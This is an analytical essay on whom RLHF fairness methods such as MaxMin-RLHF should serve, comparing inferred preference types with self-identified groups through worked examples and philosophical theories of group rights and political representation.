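# Inferred Preference Types or Self-Identified Groups: Whom Should AI Training Be Fair To?

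## Two kinds of groups and why the choice between them matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, chiefly large language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which leaves it able to continue almost anything, including harmful material. Developers then adjust it to give answers that people judge to be better. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still calls RLHF the dominant technique for this and describes four steps. First, people rank candidate outputs. Second, where several people ranked the same output, developers combine their rankings. Third, developers use the rankings to build a reward model, which scores any output for how much people would like it. Fourth, they tune the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

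The people who do the ranking (raters) disagree, and much of their disagreement reflects different preferences rather than error. One rater wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one. A developer who wants the system to treat raters fairly must choose a unit of fairness, the entity whose welfare the developer compares with that of others. A single rater supplies few comparisons, so much of the research uses groups, which requires deciding what counts as a group.

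An algorithm can sort raters into preference types, which are sets of people whose recorded choices look alike. Or developers can use self-identified groups, whose members recognise and claim their own membership, as Catholics or Scots do. The choice matters because the same ten people with the same tastes can end up with quite different "fair" systems depending on how someone divides them.

### How averaging drops a minority

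Reward models usually rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the probability that a rater picks x over y is

exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The model uses one set of scores for everybody, so it treats all raters as noisy copies of a single person. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when raters are of different types, the fitted model's choice probabilities are an average of the types' probabilities, weighted by each type's share of the data.

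Suppose that 80% of raters pick answer X over answer Y nine times out of ten, and the other 20% pick X only one time in ten. The fitted probability of X is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which is a reasonable record of a split population. The problem arises in tuning, when developers maximise the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting model. This multiplies the starting odds of X over Y by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' scores, here about 1.05. With even starting odds and β at 0.1, the tuned system gives X about 35,000 times as often as Y, so the 20% of raters who usually prefer Y almost never get it.

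Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between the single reward model and the one that would suit a given type. The bound grows as that type's choices become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. They call this an impossibility result, but it is a modest one, since the average of two different things can't equal both. The proof's definition of "minority" matters more for the question of groups. It refers to the type whose choices lie farthest from everyone else's, which need not be the smallest type or a minority in any social sense.

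In their experiments with two equally large sets of simulated raters, a single reward model predicted the choices of one set with 66.8% accuracy and of the other with 70.4%. At a ratio of two to one, accuracy for the smaller set fell to 48.8%, and at ten to one to 42%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model had learned to favour the answers that those raters rejected.

The single model also does not reliably track average welfare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. If it is unknown which comparisons came from the same person, the mild preferences of many people and the strong preferences of a few can produce the same data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular variant that skips the separate reward model, instead follows the Borda count, a voting score that reflects how often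 an option beats its rivals.

### MaxMin-RLHF, step by step

The remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed has become the reference point for fairness between groups of raters. It runs as follows.

1. The developers fix the number of types in advance and start one reward model for each.
2. For every rater, the algorithm works out how probable each reward model makes that rater's whole record, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices. The rater goes to the reward model with the highest product.
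3. The algorithm refits each reward model, using only the comparisons of the raters now assigned to it.
4. It repeats the assignment and the refitting until the results settle.
5. The developers then train the language model. In each round they find the type with the lowest expected reward under the current system and push the system towards that type's reward model, with the usual penalty for drift.

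The sorting is a version of expectation–maximisation, a standard way of estimating hidden categories. The final step applies the maximin rule, which picks the option under which the worst-off group does best.

Each rater is assigned entirely to one type. Suppose one reward model gives a rater's three recorded choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The products are 0.336 and 0.27, so the rater is assigned to the first type, even though one more answer could have changed the result.

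The method worked as intended in tests. In an experiment with film reviews, 80% of the preference data favoured positive sentiment and 20% favoured brevity. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was positive and short. In a larger experiment, the smaller set of raters preferred the system trained with ordinary RLHF on ten-to-one data to the untuned baseline only 45% of the time. They preferred the MaxMin-RLHF system to the baseline 60% of the time, with no loss for the larger set.

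Neither experiment used human raters, however. A sentiment classifier and a rule about length simulated the film-review raters, and GPT-4 simulated the rest, with instructions about what to prefer. The experimenters mixed 60 simulated training raters from two planted groups and told the algorithm to look for two types. After four rounds, it had sorted all 60 correctly. This is good evidence that the algorithm finds sharply separated types where they exist, but no evidence that real people fall into such types.

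Later researchers have mostly kept the worst-off objective and changed other parts of the method. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the original method, though meant to protect minorities, serves a minority poorly once it falls below roughly 20% of the population. This happens because a small type has little data from which to fit its own reward model. Their version learns features common to all raters from the whole dataset and fits only the differences separately. It assumes that the developers already know who belongs to which group, but a footnote adds that one could run the clustering algorithm instead, as though the two kinds of groups were interchangeable.

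Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, dropped the reinforcement learning. They blend the output probabilities of ready-made models, each trained for a single preference, using weights chosen to solve the maximin problem. They also noticed that the minimum reward means little unless all the rewards are on a common scale. If one type's reward model scores every answer lower than the others do, that type always counts as the worst off and the other types no longer affect the result. Raters' choices alone do not provide a common scale.

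Other work changes the objective. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two methods that learn preference types and then minimise the largest regret of any subgroup. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats the worst case as one setting in a family of averaging rules. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clusters but drops maximin, and scores each cluster with its own reward model. In its simulation of 60 raters, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Yet even with tidy artificial raters, the clusters only partly matched the three planted groups, with an agreement score of 0.443 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give.

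In the newest variant, developers again name the groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let groups overlap, let the system give different answers to different users, and compare each group's result with the best it could have had from a single fixed mix of answers. On human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's best fixed mix was worth on average 1.08 times what the group got, against 1.28 times under a method that ignores groups. The data required grows only slowly with the number of groups but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest one, so a developer can include many groups more easily than very small ones.

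### Preference types, self-identified groups and ascribed groups

In much of this literature, researchers move between the two kinds of group without noting the difference. Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method by saying that differences in race, ethnicity, age and gender lead to "natural sub-groups", but their algorithm sorts people by their choices and uses none of these attributes. No step checks whether the resulting types are related to those demographic groups. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) likewise lists hidden user types alongside contrasts between demographic groups as ways to uncover structure in the same preference data.

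An algorithm creates a preference type by dividing up a dataset, and the type's members needn't know that it exists. The division depends on which questions the developers asked, how many types they requested and how seriously the raters took the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often respond without holding any opinion, and found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A cluster built from such responses may group people by mood or by how they read the instructions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a mathematical finding by Chidambaram and colleagues that, even when raters are honest, choices between two options may not be enough to tell hidden subpopulations apart without extra structure such as a third response option.

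The members of a self-identified group regard themselves as one people, congregation or movement, even though they may disagree about nearly everything an AI system could say.

An ascribed group is one that other people assign someone to, whether or not that person accepts the label. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), which requires a reward model to be equally accurate across demographic groups, takes the demographic attributes from annotations or pretrained classifiers. A classifier's guess at a person's ethnicity is a clear case of ascription. The groups in the scheme by Brodkey and colleagues can also be ascribed, because developers name them in advance using whatever the system can observe about a user, such as settings and stored memory, and may not ask the members.

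Real data is often only partly self-identified. People tick their own box on a census form, but a statistical office wrote the list of boxes. Someone who finds no box that fits picks the nearest one or "other", and then appears in the published table under a group they might never claim. Rater datasets that copy census categories have the same problem. The term "self-identified" fits such data less well for people whose own word for themselves isn't on the list.

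Wu and Bodhwani's survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), comes closest to drawing these distinctions. It separates explicit descriptors, such as nationality or age, from people's observed judgements and from hidden structure that a model infers. Wu and Bodhwani note that a component that predicts choices well need not correspond to any stable value, community or social group, and that predictive fit alone is not enough to call it a "human constituency". The rater studies would have to test which kind of grouping predicts better.

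### Ten raters

A small example shows how much the choice of groups matters. Ten raters judge a system that can answer in style 1 or style 2. Six belong to identity group A, where four prefer style 1 and two prefer style 2. The other four belong to identity group B, where three prefer style 1 and one prefers style 2. The system uses style 1 with probability q, and each rater's utility is the probability of getting their preferred style.

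Group A's average utility is (4q + 2(1 − q))/6, or (1 + q)/3. Group B's is (3q + (1 − q))/4, or (1 + 2q)/4. Both rise with q, so maximin over A and B sets q to 1. If the same people are grouped by preference instead, the seven style-1 raters average q and the three style-2 raters average 1 − q. The lower average is then highest at q = 0.5, where the two are equal.

| Average utility | Maximin over A and B (q = 1) | Maximin over preference types (q = 0.5) |
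|---|---|---|
| Group A (6 raters) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Group B (4 raters) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Style-1 raters (7) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Style-2 raters (3) | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| All ten | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Under the identity groups, three people out of ten get nothing, and the fairness rule does not detect this because they are a minority inside each group. A developer would have got the same outcome by ignoring groups and maximising the overall average. The best argument for preference types is that they pick out the people whom the system disappoints.

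The remedy lowers average utility from 0.70 to 0.50 and gives three people as much influence over the system as seven. The result also depends on how many types the algorithm is set to find. With only one type, q returns to 1. A developer who sets that number therefore makes a large part of the fairness decision, perhaps without noticing. Wu and Bodhwani describe a related problem with schemes that weight every component equally, where splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence although nobody has changed their mind.

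The conflict would disappear if the system could give each rater their own style. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user who want opposite things. Any fixed mix of answers yields an average welfare of 0.5, while a system that can tell the types apart achieves 1. But among the ten raters, a system that knows only whether each rater is in A or B would find style 1 ahead in both groups and give it to everyone. Personalising by group helps only where the groups correspond to the disagreement. Some decisions also cannot be made separately for each user, such as whether a system should help anyone with a dangerous request.

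Suppose instead that B's four members share a medical condition that makes a common piece of the system's dietary advice dangerous to them, that the advice appears in both styles, and that no comparison in the dataset concerns diet. The clustering algorithm takes only the raters' answers as input. If A's members had the condition instead, the answers would be the same, and so would the clusters. No choice of algorithm or number of types can reveal which group has the condition, because the answers don't contain that information. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that respondents cannot select viewpoints that are never among the candidates.

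Suppose the danger lowers each B member's utility by 0.4. With q at 0.5, B's true average drops to 0.10 while A's stays at 0.50, but the reward models still show 0.50 for both preference types. The algorithm scattered B's members across both types, so even if someone measured the harm and included it, the types' averages would fall only to 0.33 and 0.37, and B's heavy loss would look like a mild loss for everybody.

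A reward model fitted to B's answers would also miss the danger, since it would learn from the same questions. The identity group's advantage is instead that its members know who they are, so they can compare experiences, find out that the advice is making them ill, and send someone to complain. Four strangers in a latent cluster can't do that, because none of them knows about the other three.

### The question and the four tests

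Can an inferred type have the standing of a constituency? A constituency is a set of people entitled to be represented together and to hold their representative to account. Standing can be moral, which means being owed something in one's own right, or political, which means being entitled to take part and to object.

Whether we need to decide whom training should be fair to depends on what raters are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence, or hold some authority of their own as representatives of the wider population. If their choices are evidence about what people like, a preference type is a statistical tool and should be judged by how well it predicts. But maximin lets one group's interests decide how training changes the system next, and its defenders justify this as fairness to that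 group. That justification only works if there is someone to whom the fairness is owed.

The case against inferred types rests on four tests: voice, accountability, contestability and stable membership. A group has voice if its members can speak as a group and raise a matter that nobody asked them about, as B's members could with the dietary advice. It has accountability if they can hold to account whoever acts in their name. It has contestability if they can, in practice, challenge how someone classified or treated them and get it changed. Raters in the MaxMin-RLHF procedure have nothing to challenge because they never learn their type. A group has stable membership if the same people end up together when the developers draw a new sample, change the questions or request a different number of types. Only stability has a ready technical form, and Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking it by resampling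 before anyone reads a social meaning into a cluster.

Self-identified groups don't pass these tests automatically. A group can have a name and a history but no spokesperson chosen by its members, or its spokesperson may speak only for the majority. The two members of A who like style 2 got nothing from a rule that counted their group as well served, and they may also have had no one to speak for them.

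## Can people who share only preferences hold a moral claim together?

A developer who ignores some raters' tastes may wrong each of them separately, much as a thief who robs ten people commits ten thefts, or may wrong them as a group. Maximin over preference types seems to be based on the idea that the group is wronged, because it compares the types' averages without regard to how any single member is doing.

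In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, Peter Jones defines a group right as one that a group holds as a group, rather than one that its members hold individually. The usual example is a nation's right to govern itself. But if only members of an indigenous minority may fish certain waters, and each may fish alone, then each member has an individual right that outsiders lack. Fairness to preference types could be like the fishing right, with each person holding a separate claim to fair treatment.

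Defenders of group rights disagree about who or what holds them. On the corporate conception, the group holds the right as a single entity with its own moral standing. On the collective conception, the members hold the right jointly, and the moral standing belongs only to them. The case for preference types holding rights is weak on the corporate conception and much stronger on the collective one.

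### Groups with a unity of their own

Most defenders of the corporate conception think a group needs some unity before anyone can owe it anything. In 1984, Peter French looked for that unity in organisation. He distinguished aggregates, such as a crowd, the people at a bus stop or a country's middle-income earners, from conglomerates, such as the Red Cross or the US Congress. A conglomerate has rules, offices and a way of reaching decisions, and it stays the same organisation when people join and leave. Any rights an aggregate has are just the rights of the people in it.

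A preference type such as "raters who choose short answers" is an aggregate in French's sense, a statistical category like "middle-income earners". But French's test also excludes many self-identified groups. The Catholic Church is a conglomerate, but Scots as a people have no procedure for deciding anything together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adina Preda concluded in 2012 that ethnic and linguistic groups without decision procedures hold no rights as groups, though their members have rights. Anyone who rejects preference types for lack of organisation should therefore reject most of the groups on a census form too.

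Under Dwight Newman's test (2011), a set becomes a different set whenever its membership changes, while a collectivity remains the same one. Collectivities, which include cultural groups and hockey teams, don't have to be formally organised, but they do need central values and a structure that distinguishes members from everyone else. A preference type might seem to qualify, since its reward model could stand in for the values and the assignment rule for the structure, and a developer can keep talking about "type 2" while raters come and go.

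The resemblance is weak, though. In MaxMin-RLHF, the algorithm refits each reward model to the raters it has just assigned to that model, so when the members change, the supposed values change too. A developer could freeze the reward model, but then the type would persist only as a description that different people fit at different times, like "people over six feet tall." Newman also thinks that a collectivity depends on its members' relationships with one another and their beliefs about those relationships, and strangers in a latent cluster have neither.

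Other accounts depend on how members feel about one another. Marlies Galenkamp requires strong solidarity within the group, and Michael McDonald requires a shared understanding among members that they are bound to one another. Preference types meet neither requirement. Self-identified groups do better, although someone who ticked the nearest box on a form may feel no tie to the others who ticked it.

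How much these failures matter depends on what rights are for. On the choice theory, having a right means controlling whether someone else performs a duty, so a group with no way to choose can't have one. On the interest theory, a right protects its holder's interests, even if the holder can't act. Keith Graham similarly argues that a group can flourish or suffer injustice without being able to act. The members of a preference type can do badly even though the type itself can't act.

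### Jones's pedestrians

Joseph Raz, an interest theorist, gave the collective conception its most influential form. A collective right exists, in his view, when three conditions hold:

1. Some people's interests justify placing someone else under a duty.
2. What these people want is a public good, they have an interest in it because they belong to a group, and the right entitles them to that good.
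3. No single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

Here, a public good is open to everyone in the group, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for the rest.

Jones thinks even this is too strict, because Raz's second condition suggests that people must belong to a group before they can claim anything together. He imagines a city whose heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in walking safely can't oblige the authorities to build a network of walkways, but the interest of all the pedestrians together may. If so, the pedestrians have a joint right to the walkways, although they have no organisation and no common culture or ancestry. Only their shared interest makes them a group. Jones wants to show that the idea of a collective right allows for such a right, and doesn't insist that pedestrians really have it.

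The argument about the pedestrians could also apply to raters. A language model that gives everyone the same mix of answers is close to a public good, since one person's use leaves the model unchanged. A single rater's wish for shorter answers would hardly oblige a developer to retrain the model, but the same wish in a hundred thousand people might, even if they didn't know about one another. This argument requires none of the conditions that preference types failed to meet above, so it is the most promising argument for their moral standing.

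Newman objects that if the members hold a right jointly, every arrival or departure produces a new right-holder. Jones replies that cultural, linguistic and religious groups change constantly, and that this has little practical effect as long as the members' interests stay reasonably continuous. By the same reasoning, the membership of a preference type could change with little practical effect as long as its members kept wanting the same thing.

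The pedestrian example gives only limited support to claims by preference types. One reason is that a shared interest makes the pedestrians a group, and people's choices may not reveal their interests. The four members of group B whose medical condition makes the dietary advice dangerous resemble the pedestrians more closely than any preference cluster does. They share an interest in safety, and on Jones's argument they could have a joint claim even if B had no name and they had never met.

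The other limit is the group's size, which Raz holds affects both whether the group has a right and how strong that right is. Jones finds this hard to deny when a linguistic minority wants public services in its own language, given what the services cost. Maximin does not depend on size, so it would treat one rater against nine just as it treated three against seven. Raz's account might support some duty to the three style-2 raters, such as giving style-2 responses 30% of the time, but it gives no reason to treat the two types as equals.

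### Preda's objection

Preda (2013) argues in *Group rights and shared interests* that the collective conception can't produce group rights. She uses an earlier version of Jones's example, in which cyclists want cycle paths. She questions what sharing an interest adds if one cyclist's interest is too weak to oblige the city to build them.

Preda finds it implausible that sharing an interest gives it more weight. If many people value something, that may be evidence that it is valuable, but it doesn't make it more valuable. She compares shared interests to an orchestra in which everybody plays the same note, which only makes that note louder.

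Alternatively, each interest might stay as weak as before while the total grows. Preda accepts that numbers could count in this way, and that a duty to save many people from paralysis might outweigh a duty to save one person's life. But then the total justifies the duty, and the right is only a label added afterwards for the people who benefit. For interest theorists such as Raz, this is the wrong order, because they want rights to explain duties.

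She then asks who would hold the right. On her account, people hold something jointly when each of them is necessary and only all of them together are sufficient, as when several people lift heavy furniture. If cyclists held their right this way, it would vanish when one of them moved away, and a newcomer would have no part in it. Preda thinks it more sensible to give each cyclist an individual right, perhaps to a fair share of resources. The city can meet many such rights at once by building a path, if enough people want one. She treats clean air and class-action lawsuits the same way. It may take many people's interests to establish that someone breached a duty, but each claimant has a separate right.

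The furniture comparison is probably too strict. A petition that needs 1,000 signatures and has 1,500 doesn't lapse when one signatory withdraws, and the organisers can add new names. A joint right could have a similar threshold, and it would then survive the ordinary movement of people in and out of a city or a preference type. Preda's membership argument seems to show only that one way of defining "jointly" fails.

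Her point about separate benefits is harder to answer. Each cyclist rides the path as an individual. Similarly, a rater who likes short answers enjoys one whatever anyone else receives. If people can enjoy the benefit one at a time, and their separate interests justify it, a further right that belongs to the group seems to add nothing. On this view, the raters in a preference type have individual claims to fair treatment, and the type is only a way for the developer to satisfy many of those claims with little effort.

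Denise Réaume calls a good participatory if one person can enjoy it only when others enjoy it too, as with friendship, a team game or a living language. Self-identified groups often care about such goods, whereas a person who likes bullet points can enjoy them whether or not anyone else does. Preda replies that a linguistic minority can demand schooling or broadcasting from outsiders, but these are resources that divide into individual shares. Conversation in the language has to come from the group's own members, so a right to it would be a right against members who don't want to speak the language. She notes that many people who speak Irish competently, and who have an interest in its survival, use English every day. If she is right, even language groups have no joint claim on a developer; otherwise, their claim rests on a participatory good that members of a preference type typically lack.

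### Is a shared preference a shared interest?

Everything so far has assumed that people who choose alike have an interest in common. They may not.

People who have gone without something for a long time often stop wanting it. Jon Elster described this pattern in *Sour Grapes* (1983), and Amartya Sen used similar cases to argue that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well deprived people live. Suppose speakers of a small language have only ever had clumsy machine translation and are now pleased with any answer they can follow. A reward model fitted to their choices would give high scores to answers that other raters would reject, so training under maximin would prioritize another group even though these speakers are poorly served. Asking people which group they belong to doesn't solve this problem, since an entire community can adapt to bad treatment, but it does let someone compare what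 the community receives with what others get.

Other preferences are real but slight. Raz's first condition requires interests that can justify a duty, and a liking for bullet points probably can't, even when many people share it. Critics of Raz worry about adding up small interests in this way. Rights usually protect a person against the sum of other people's small gains, and a right based on such a sum could override that protection. If a hundred thousand people find safety warnings mildly tedious, that shouldn't outweigh serious harm to ten people who need the warnings.

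Developers still have reason to consider slight preferences, because even when little is at stake for anyone, it can be unfair for the same people to get their way every time, as in a family where one child always chooses the film. The three style-2 raters have this kind of complaint when q is 1. But their complaint is about taking turns, and it seems too minor to justify the rule one would use to divide medicine.

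Raters also judge outputs that will never affect them. A paid rater may compare two replies to a grieving widow, or decide whether a joke about someone else's religion is hateful. The interest theory would give any right to the widow or the believers, since their interests are at stake. Ronald Dworkin called a preference about what other people should have an external preference. He argued that counting such preferences gives people a say in how the state treats others, when they should have a say only over their own lives. A reward model fitted to mixed tasks combines external preferences with preferences about what raters want for themselves. A type that emerges from judgements about hateful jokes may consist of people who share a moral outlook. We might have good reason to consult them, but they aren't the ones who lose if the system gets it wrong. In Coyne's terms, we would be consulting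 them as evidence, not as people with authority of their own.

### Responsibility for tastes

Even when a preference reflects an interest, satisfying it may be the responsibility of the person who holds it. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), Dworkin gives the example of Louis, who deliberately acquires expensive tastes. If justice meant making everyone equally satisfied, society would have to give Louis more money than his neighbours. Dworkin concluded that justice should equalise resources instead, and leave people to pay for tastes they identify with. He made an exception for a craving that someone wishes they didn't have, because it is more like a handicap.

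By this standard, the style-2 raters have an expensive taste. Moving q from 1 to 0.5 gives these three people 0.5 each, a total gain of 1.5, but takes 0.5 from each of the seven others, a total loss of 3.5. Their taste is expensive only because most people don't share it, and if the numbers were reversed, the taste for style 1 would be the expensive one. G. A. Cohen made roughly this objection to Dworkin, arguing that a person who never chose a taste and can't easily lose it has had bad luck if it turns out to be expensive.

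John Roemer turned the distinction between choice and luck into a formal theory. In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), he sorts people into "types" that are nearly the opposite of a clustering algorithm's. People of the same type share the same unchosen circumstances, such as their parents' income, and each society decides which circumstances count. Roemer treats differences between people of the same type as their own doing. To judge a policy, he compares people who hold the same rank within their own types, takes the lowest outcome at each rank, and averages these outcomes over all ranks.

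Suppose that A and B are two kinds of upbringing. When q is above 0.5, A's members do no better than B's at any rank, so Roemer's rule maximises A's average, (1 + q)/3. This average is highest when q is 1, and values of q below 0.5 do worse still. Roemer's rule therefore gives the same result as maximin over A and B, and the three style-2 raters get nothing. If they are responsible for their own tastes, they have no complaint about unequal opportunity.

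Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, draw on the same tradition to defend grouping people by their values. They use a language model to write a short description of the values that seem to explain a rater's judgements, and can then group people whose descriptions predict similar judgements. They point out that people can choose at least some of their values but not their country of birth. It may therefore be fairer to represent someone by values they endorse on reflection than by a group they never chose to join.

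This is a reasonable argument about representation, but it fits badly with maximin. Dworkin treats identifying with a taste as a reason to pay for it oneself, while Sorensen and colleagues treat endorsing a value as a reason for a system to respect it. They can both be right, if endorsement strengthens a person's claim to be described accurately and weakens their claim to compensation. But maximin over preference types comes close to compensating people, because it moves the system towards whoever is worst off, to the others' disadvantage. If a developer defends maximin by saying that people choose their values, Dworkin would use the same point against it.

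The argument also depends on people endorsing the values they are grouped by, which no clustering algorithm can establish. Sorensen and colleagues concede that their profiles are guesses, that several different values could explain the same ratings, and that it might be better for people to write their own profiles. They suggest letting people edit what the model wrote. A rater who reads a profile, corrects it and accepts it has done much of what members of a self-identified group do, and the case for fairness to value groups is strongest for such people. Even so, Sorensen and colleagues would keep collecting demographic data to find disparities between groups.

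Religion shows that firing someone for a trait they chose can still be discrimination. Thomsen (2011), in *But some groups are more equal than others*, considers a convert who deliberately changed religion and could change again. She is responsible for her faith in the ordinary sense, yet an employer who fired her for it would be discriminating. Thomsen also quotes Tom Campbell's reply to arguments from immutability, which is that the issue is whether it was proper to demand the trait in the first place. By the same reasoning, whether a rater could learn to like style 1 matters less than whether the developer had a decent reason for offering nothing else.

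### Social salience

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a philosopher of discrimination, limits discrimination to socially salient groups, whether or not their members chose to belong. A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it shapes how people deal with one another across many areas of life. Groups based on race, sex or religion qualify. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives groups based on musical or culinary tastes as examples that typically don't.

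Most preference types fail that requirement, because nobody can recognise a member in the street and no landlord treats one differently. The requirement matters because a person who faces prejudice at work, from the police and when renting a flat suffers more from one further slight than someone who faces no prejudice elsewhere. A system that serves an ethnic minority badly may add to the disadvantages its members already face, but people who prefer short answers probably face no other disadvantages because of that preference.

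Thomsen rejects the restriction. Thomsen sees no obvious reason why, other things being equal, firing people because their first names have three syllables wrongs them less than firing them for their religion. If we protect only listed groups and can't justify the list, we treat everyone outside it arbitrarily. According to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, Benjamin Eidelson similarly objects that people who build salience into the definition of discrimination may bring in their moral conclusions without defending them. He would rather define the act first and then ask when it is wrong. Against Thomsen, the encyclopedia notes that some arbitrary treatment, such as hiring by coin toss, doesn't look like discrimination.

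The dispute matters less for preference types than it may seem. Lippert-Rasmussen's requirement is about what counts as discrimination, and a developer who neglects a non-salient type may still treat its members unfairly in other ways. Salience can also change. The older encyclopedia entry imagines a society in which thumb length determines a person's place, and thumb length would be salient there. If companies carried an inferred type from one service to the next, and it affected the prices and job advertisements people saw, the type could become salient even if its members never learned its name.

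Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, has a test that suits the rater case better. Under this test, a group matters in thinking about social justice when membership is part of the cause of disadvantage and people could act to change it. If people with surnames from A to M earned more than people with surnames from N to Z by coincidence, the poorer people would have a complaint about poverty, but their surnames would play no part in it. Dalits in India are different because belonging to the group helps explain why its members are poor.

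Preference types only partly pass this test. When tuning almost eliminates the answers that 20% of raters prefer, those raters lose out because of the preference that defines their type. But Lyon has in mind lasting features of a society that affect much of a person's life, though Lyon thinks the difference is one of degree. French used people at a bus stop as an example of a mere aggregate. Lyon, following Iris Marion Young and Jean-Paul Sartre, treats a bus queue as a latent group, whose members might organise if the fares rose. Asylum seekers in Britain began as a scattered population who had filled in the same application, and in Lyon's account they are becoming a social group, with campaigns and a sense of solidarity. A preference type could also become a social group, but only if its members found out that they belonged to it.

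### Only persons have claims

Individualists think that most of this discussion is wrong to look for moral standing in groups. Jan Narveson argues that only individuals can literally make decisions or have values. Michael Hartney holds that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value, and that moral rights can therefore belong only to them. On this view, neither "type 2" nor "the Scots" has a claim on a developer. Individualists treat such groups as ways to keep track of what happens to people, and think we should judge them by how well they do that.

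The example of the ten raters gives this position some support. If each rater counts separately, seven have utility q and three have 1 − q, and the worst-off individual does best when q is 0.5. Maximin over preference types also gave 0.5. Using types produced the correct maximin answer in this example because everyone in a type had exactly the same utility, so the type's average equaled each member's utility.

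Real types aren't so uniform. Half the members of one type might have a utility of 0.9 and half 0.1, while everyone in another has 0.45. The averages are 0.5 and 0.45, so maximin over types helps the second type, although the worst-off people are all in the first. People can also be sorted into the wrong type. The rater whose choices had probabilities of 0.336 and 0.27 under two reward models was assigned entirely to the first type. If the two types were equally likely beforehand, the chance that this assignment was correct is only about 55%. For an individualist, that is a possible wrong to a particular person, and a developer should carry the uncertainty forward.

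Developers still need groups, if only because most of the people a system will affect have never rated anything. Lyon, who agrees that only persons matter in the end, gives a similar reason for treating groups as units of concern. A change in a group's position affects people who aren't yet born, and nobody can list them individually. Believing that only persons matter in the end therefore doesn't settle which groups to count. A developer could sort the same ten people by preference to find out whose tastes the system neglects, and by medical condition to find out whom the dietary advice is making ill. On this view, neither grouping has a moral claim of its own, so the developer doesn't have to decide which is the true one.

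## Voice, accountability and contest: what political theory asks of a constituency

A developer who sorts people by taste, by medical condition and in several other ways may learn a good deal about who is doing badly, but those people still have no part in what happens next. Political theorists usually expect the members of a constituency to be able to choose who speaks for them, argue about what that person should say, and remove anyone who does the job badly.

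### Aggregates, associations and social groups

In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young distinguishes aggregates, associations and social groups. An aggregate is a more or less arbitrary collection of people who share some attribute, such as the smokers an insurance company counts for its actuarial tables. Aggregation, she writes, is "from the point of view of outsiders" and doesn't express anything the members experience. An association is a group that people set up on purpose, such as a neighbourhood welcoming committee or a state with a constitution. A social group arises from the way people deal with one another, without anyone founding it, and its members stand in definite relations to each other and to everyone else.

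A preference type is an aggregate on Young's account, as it was on French's, but for a different reason. French looked for organisation, whereas Young looks for relations between people, and strangers who all prefer short answers have no such relations.

Her own example shows that people whom outsiders classify together can come to see themselves as a group. Before the British began to conquer the islands now called New Zealand, nobody thought of themselves as Maori. The people there belonged to dozens or hundreds of groups with different lineages. The English saw them as alike, and in contrast with the English they gradually came to see one another as more alike. But this change came from living with the English and with the consequences of conquest. Clustering raters involves no such encounter, since the raters leave without knowing that they have been grouped.

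Young's social groups also differ somewhat from self-identified groups. She thinks the groups that matter most for justice are structural, made up of people in similar positions within the institutions and relationships that shape their prospects. She borrows Marilyn Frye's comparison with a birdcage, in which no single wire explains why the bird can't fly. Good jobs require at least forty hours a week all year round, and women do most of the unpaid care, so they earn less, depend more on a partner's income, and risk poverty if the couple separates. A woman who says being a woman means little to her still faces the same employers. On this account, people have a claim to political attention because of their position in society, whether or not they identify with others who share it.

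That suggests inferred types and self-identified groups may not be the only options. Members of a group could share a grievance before anyone has named the group or identified with it.

### Interests, opinions and perspectives

The book's next chapter, which appeared in Portuguese as *Representação política, identidade e minorias* (2006), is about what one person can represent for another. Nobody can represent a whole individual, let alone thousands. A representative can represent only certain aspects of people's lives, and Young names three of them.

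Interests are whatever affects people's prospects or helps them reach their goals, such as money or political influence. Opinions are the principles, values and priorities behind a person's judgement of what should be done. A perspective is the experience and understanding that come with a social position. People who share a position notice things that people in other positions miss, although they may disagree with each other about what to do. Someone can therefore represent the perspective of women or of Muslims without claiming that all women or Muslims want the same policies.

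A preference type mixes interests with opinions and mostly misses perspectives. When a rater picks the answer that would help them more, the choice reflects an interest. When the rater decides whether a joke is hateful, it reflects an opinion. The reward model stores both as a higher score for one answer than for another. It cannot record a perspective, because people express perspectives largely by raising new questions, and the developers have already written the questions.

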